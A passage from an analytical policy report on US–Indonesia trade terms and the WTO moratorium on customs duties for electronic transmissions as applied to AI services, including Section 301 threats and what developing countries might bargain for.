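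The exchange made sense for Indonesia at the time. It exported $31 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, according to Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026). A tariff 13 percentage points higher would have cost about $4 billion a year if trade had stayed the same. A 10 percent duty on AI services would raise at most about $250 million in Indonesia.

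The two governments signed the full agreement on 19 February 2026. Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat announced in *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) that the United States would charge no tariff on 1,819 Indonesian products. Within days, the United States lost the tariff threat behind the deal. The US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not base these tariffs on an emergency powers law, and customs officers stopped collecting them on 24 February, according to CFR's *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*.

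The United States soon found other grounds for tariffs. *Indonesia seeks better US tariff terms after 10% forced-labor duty* (Juwita, 2026) reports that in July Washington imposed a 10 percent duty over forced labour. On 25 November it proposed tariffs of up to 18 percent under Section 301, claiming that Indonesia has too much factory capacity. The agreement does not stop this, because it allows either side to impose additional tariffs against unfair trade, import surges or threats to its economic security.

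Indonesia still has no agreement with the United States in force. On 8 December its economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said he expected to conclude the deal in December or January, according to Antara News' *Indonesia eyes US reciprocal tariff deal by December or January* (2026). The deal takes effect 90 days after both governments confirm that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date, so it would normally apply from March 2027 at the earliest. Until then Indonesia has no treaty obligation to the United States to delete the tariff heading, but raising the rate from zero would probably end the negotiations.

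Hartarto compared Indonesia's 18 percent with the rates its competitors face:

| Country | US tariff, by Hartarto's figures |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35 percent |
| India | 25 percent |
| Singapore | 20 percent |
| Indonesia and Thailand | 18 percent |
| Japan and South Korea | 15 percent |

These tariff rates do not correspond to countries' promises on digital duties. Singapore is one of the 23 members that promised the United States duty-free transmissions, yet it faces a higher tariff than Indonesia. India has not made that promise and faces a tariff 7 points higher than Indonesia's, but it also disagrees with Washington about much else. Indonesia's clearest gain is therefore the product exemptions, which it received in return for a whole package of concessions.

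### Which US deals stand?

CCIA called all ten agreements binding in August 2026, but each takes effect only after both governments complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. The delay after that ranges from none for Cambodia to 90 days for Indonesia. As Indonesia's case shows, a signed agreement therefore does not yet guarantee duty-free treatment.

The Supreme Court ruling also removed a penalty in several agreements. The texts with Guatemala, Bangladesh and Taiwan let the United States restore its earlier "reciprocal" tariff if the partner signs certain digital agreements with other countries. Because the ruling struck down those tariffs, the United States would need another legal basis to restore them.

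The United States has only a framework for an interim agreement with India, which it announced on 6 February 2026. Global Trade Alert's *US Administration's commitments under the U.S.-India agreement* (2026) gives no implementation date. The frameworks with the EU and South Korea support a permanent moratorium but are not treaties.

The USTR press release after Yaoundé cites commitments from "dozens of countries", including nearly all major US trading partners. That total must include older trade agreements, such as the one with Mexico and Canada. With so many commitments already in place, the United States needs little more from any one small country.

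### Section 301 and digital taxes

Section 301 is the most durable part of the US threat because it does not depend on emergency powers. The US trade office investigates a foreign practice, consults the other government and may then raise tariffs on that country's goods. It can do so if it finds the practice unreasonable and harmful to US commerce, even if the practice breaks no trade agreement. A customs duty on AI could therefore lead to retaliation even though no WTO promise now forbids it.

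The first Trump administration investigated eleven digital services taxes, including existing or planned ones in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and threatened tariffs against seven. The Biden administration waived the tariffs in return for transitional arrangements while the OECD talks continued. In 2025 the second Trump administration withdrew from those talks and ordered a new review.

Several governments then retreated. India removed its advertising levy in April 2025, Canada dropped its 3 percent tax in June to keep trade talks going, and Pakistan suspended a 5 percent tax on foreign digital firms in July. Giardini found that governments took fewer than half as many steps on direct digital taxes in the eight months after the US order as in the eight months before.

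Giardini does not claim that the order caused the whole drop, and eight months is a short period for tax laws. But total digital policy steps in the database fell by only about 4 percent, from 2,428 to 2,328, so the drop in tax measures was clearly steeper than the overall decline.

Even one extra percentage point of US tariff would cost Indonesia more than a 10 percent duty on AI could raise there. The trade-off is also poor for any other country that sells many goods to the United States and buys little AI. Countries that export little to the United States have less to lose from a tariff, but most of them are poor and have small digital markets, so their refusal to support the moratorium matters less.

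### India and Brazil held out

India has avoided giving the United States a written promise not to levy duties on electronic transmissions. Foley reports that the White House first announced that India had agreed to support the moratorium, then published a revised joint statement without that language. India probably never agreed to it. But at Yaoundé, India was ready to accept a temporary extension of the moratorium if members also renewed the promise on TRIPS complaints.

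India used its consent as a bargaining chip by keeping the moratorium temporary and asking for something in return. It kept the right to charge duties but won no concession, because the United States would not renew the TRIPS moratorium.

Brazil was frustrated over agriculture, and it also defended its refusal of a long extension of the moratorium by pointing to AI and 3D printing, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. The United States had stopped collecting an emergency tariff on Brazilian goods a month earlier, but it had also begun a Section 301 investigation that covers Brazil's digital policies.

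Brazil's veto won no concession on farm trade. It did prevent a commitment to forgo the duties through 2030, which matters if AI changes what the right to levy them is worth before then. Brazil's refusal also pushed the United States towards agreements among willing countries, where Brazil has no veto. Turkey dropped its objection in May, and nobody reported a concession in return.

A holdout gains most when the others cannot go ahead without it and want the agreement badly. Supporters of the moratorium wanted an agreement, but they could fall back on dozens of existing bilateral promises and the 67-member agreement, which had been ready since 2024. Brazil could make a deal harder to reach, but the supporters could go ahead without its consent.

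### What could a government ask for?

Foreign AI companies and their home governments benefit most from a no-duty promise, so they are the ones that might offer something in return.

| What a developing country might want | Who could provide it | Has anyone obtained it for a no-duty promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tariffs on its goods | The US government | Partly, as relief from tariffs that the United States had threatened |
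| No TRIPS complaints | The United States, Switzerland and others | Yes, at each renewal from 1998 until 2026 |
| Farm trade concessions | The United States, the EU and others | No, although Brazil tried |
| Chips and computing power | Chip makers, cloud companies and their governments | No known case |
| Access to AI models | AI companies and their governments | No known case |
| Data centres | AI and cloud companies | No known case |
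| Taxing rights | The supplier's home government | Only confirmation of rights they already had |

The TRIPS promise not to bring non-violation complaints is the best example of a successful exchange. The exchange worked because that promise and the moratorium on customs duties expired at the same time, and each side wanted one of them. A permanent moratorium on duties would have ended the exchange.

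Indonesia came closest to obtaining technology. The Independent's *Indonesia's president reaches a trade deal with US while in Washington* reports that joint ventures in computer chips and cooperation on critical minerals accompanied the trade agreement. But the United States wanted Indonesia's minerals, which may explain the chip ventures better than Indonesia's tariff heading for downloads does.

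Suppliers would pay no more to avoid a duty than the profit they would lose from it. In the earlier example, a country imports 2 billion dollars of AI services a year and charges a 10 percent duty, with an elasticity of −1.5. If suppliers pass on the whole duty, they lose about 267 million dollars of sales a year, or about 117 million dollars of gross profit at a 44 percent margin. If they absorb the whole duty instead, they lose about 182 million dollars of gross profit.

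Companies would therefore pay at most 120 to 180 million dollars a year for the promise, and less if they doubted that the government would charge the duty. This money could cover the running costs of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million subscriptions, priced at 20 dollars a month, for students or public employees. It would not pay for a large data centre, since one with 100 megawatts of AI chips costs several billion dollars. The promise could change a company's decision to build one only if that decision was already close.

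A government would probably do better to ask for things the supplier can provide at little cost, such as spare computing capacity at night, training for local engineers or support for a neglected language. Each might be worth more to the country than to the company. Governments could also seek a guarantee that the supplier will not cut off service without notice. These bargains are hypothetical, and a company might reasonably answer that competition already gives it reasons to offer some of them.

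A duty on electronic transmissions gives companies a reason to build data centres in the country, and a promise never to charge one removes that reason. A government that wants data centres in exchange for the promise would therefore need the same contract to include the company's commitment to build them, with a penalty if it did not.

The US agreements make some of these requests harder. All ten bar the partner from making US companies hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business. Indonesia also promised to exempt US companies from local content requirements, and several partners promised to let data leave the country freely. A government that signs such clauses gives up both the duty and some of the conditions it might have set instead.

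Most of the agreements let governments set such conditions when they are the customer, because the clauses on technology do not cover government procurement. A health ministry that buys an AI service could still ask for a copy of the model to run on its own servers. Many governments may get more bargaining power from their own purchases than from a duty, because they can offer a large contract to one company and withhold it from another, while a duty would apply to all companies.

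Taxing rights would be the most valuable concession to obtain, since a duty and an income tax are both ways to collect part of the same profit. A government could offer permanent duty-free treatment if the supplier's home country allowed a modest withholding tax on AI payments and let companies subtract it from their tax at home. The United States would be the hardest to persuade because it has left the UN tax talks and treats many taxes on its digital companies as discrimination.

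### Size, joint action and the Chinese alternative

India has the strongest bargaining position among the original objectors. It is one of the largest markets for ChatGPT and Claude by use, and it attracts data centres without offering special customs treatment. But it also has the most digital services exports to lose if other countries start charging duties, and the value of its AI imports is still small. Its market matters to companies mainly because they expect it to grow. That is a reason for India to make any promise not to charge duties a short one, since the same promise should win larger concessions later.

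Smaller countries would have to act together, since it would take about ten countries like Nigeria to match India's share of Claude use. The African, Caribbean and Pacific Group has 64 members at the WTO, enough to get attention, but they often bargain separately. In October 2026 the group submitted a paper that showed little enthusiasm for agreements among only some WTO members, though Trade β Blog points out that 40 of the 64 take part in the investment agreement.

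African governments are also split over the 67-member agreement. The continental protocol would let them charge outsiders a common duty or jointly promise not to. Once some of them have promised China, the EU and Japan not to charge duties, the group has less to bargain with.

Reliance on foreign AI also makes a country's threat to levy duties less credible. If its banks and software companies depend on one US supplier, a high duty would hurt them before it hurt the supplier, and the supplier knows this. A country that can switch its offices to a downloaded open-weight model can make the threat more credibly. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Governments can use them without a trade deal, so the models improve a country's bargaining position without requiring it to promise anything in return.

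China's commerce minister supported the 67-member agreement and wants it to take effect on time, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes WTO interim arrangements on e-commerce agreement* (2026). Both leading AI exporters therefore want duty-free access, and neither would reward a country for charging duties on the other's exports. A developing country could still ask each for a better offer on data centres, chips or training, as many already do with ports and power plants.

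The United States has tried to limit this kind of competition. Malaysia and Cambodia must consult it before signing a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", while Indonesia need only communicate with it. The agreements with Jordan and Bangladesh let the United States end the deal if either country signs such an agreement, and Taiwan's allows this for agreements with listed countries such as China. Although these clauses do not prevent Indonesian companies from running Chinese models, they make it riskier for Indonesia's government to use a digital agreement with China as leverage in negotiations with the United States.
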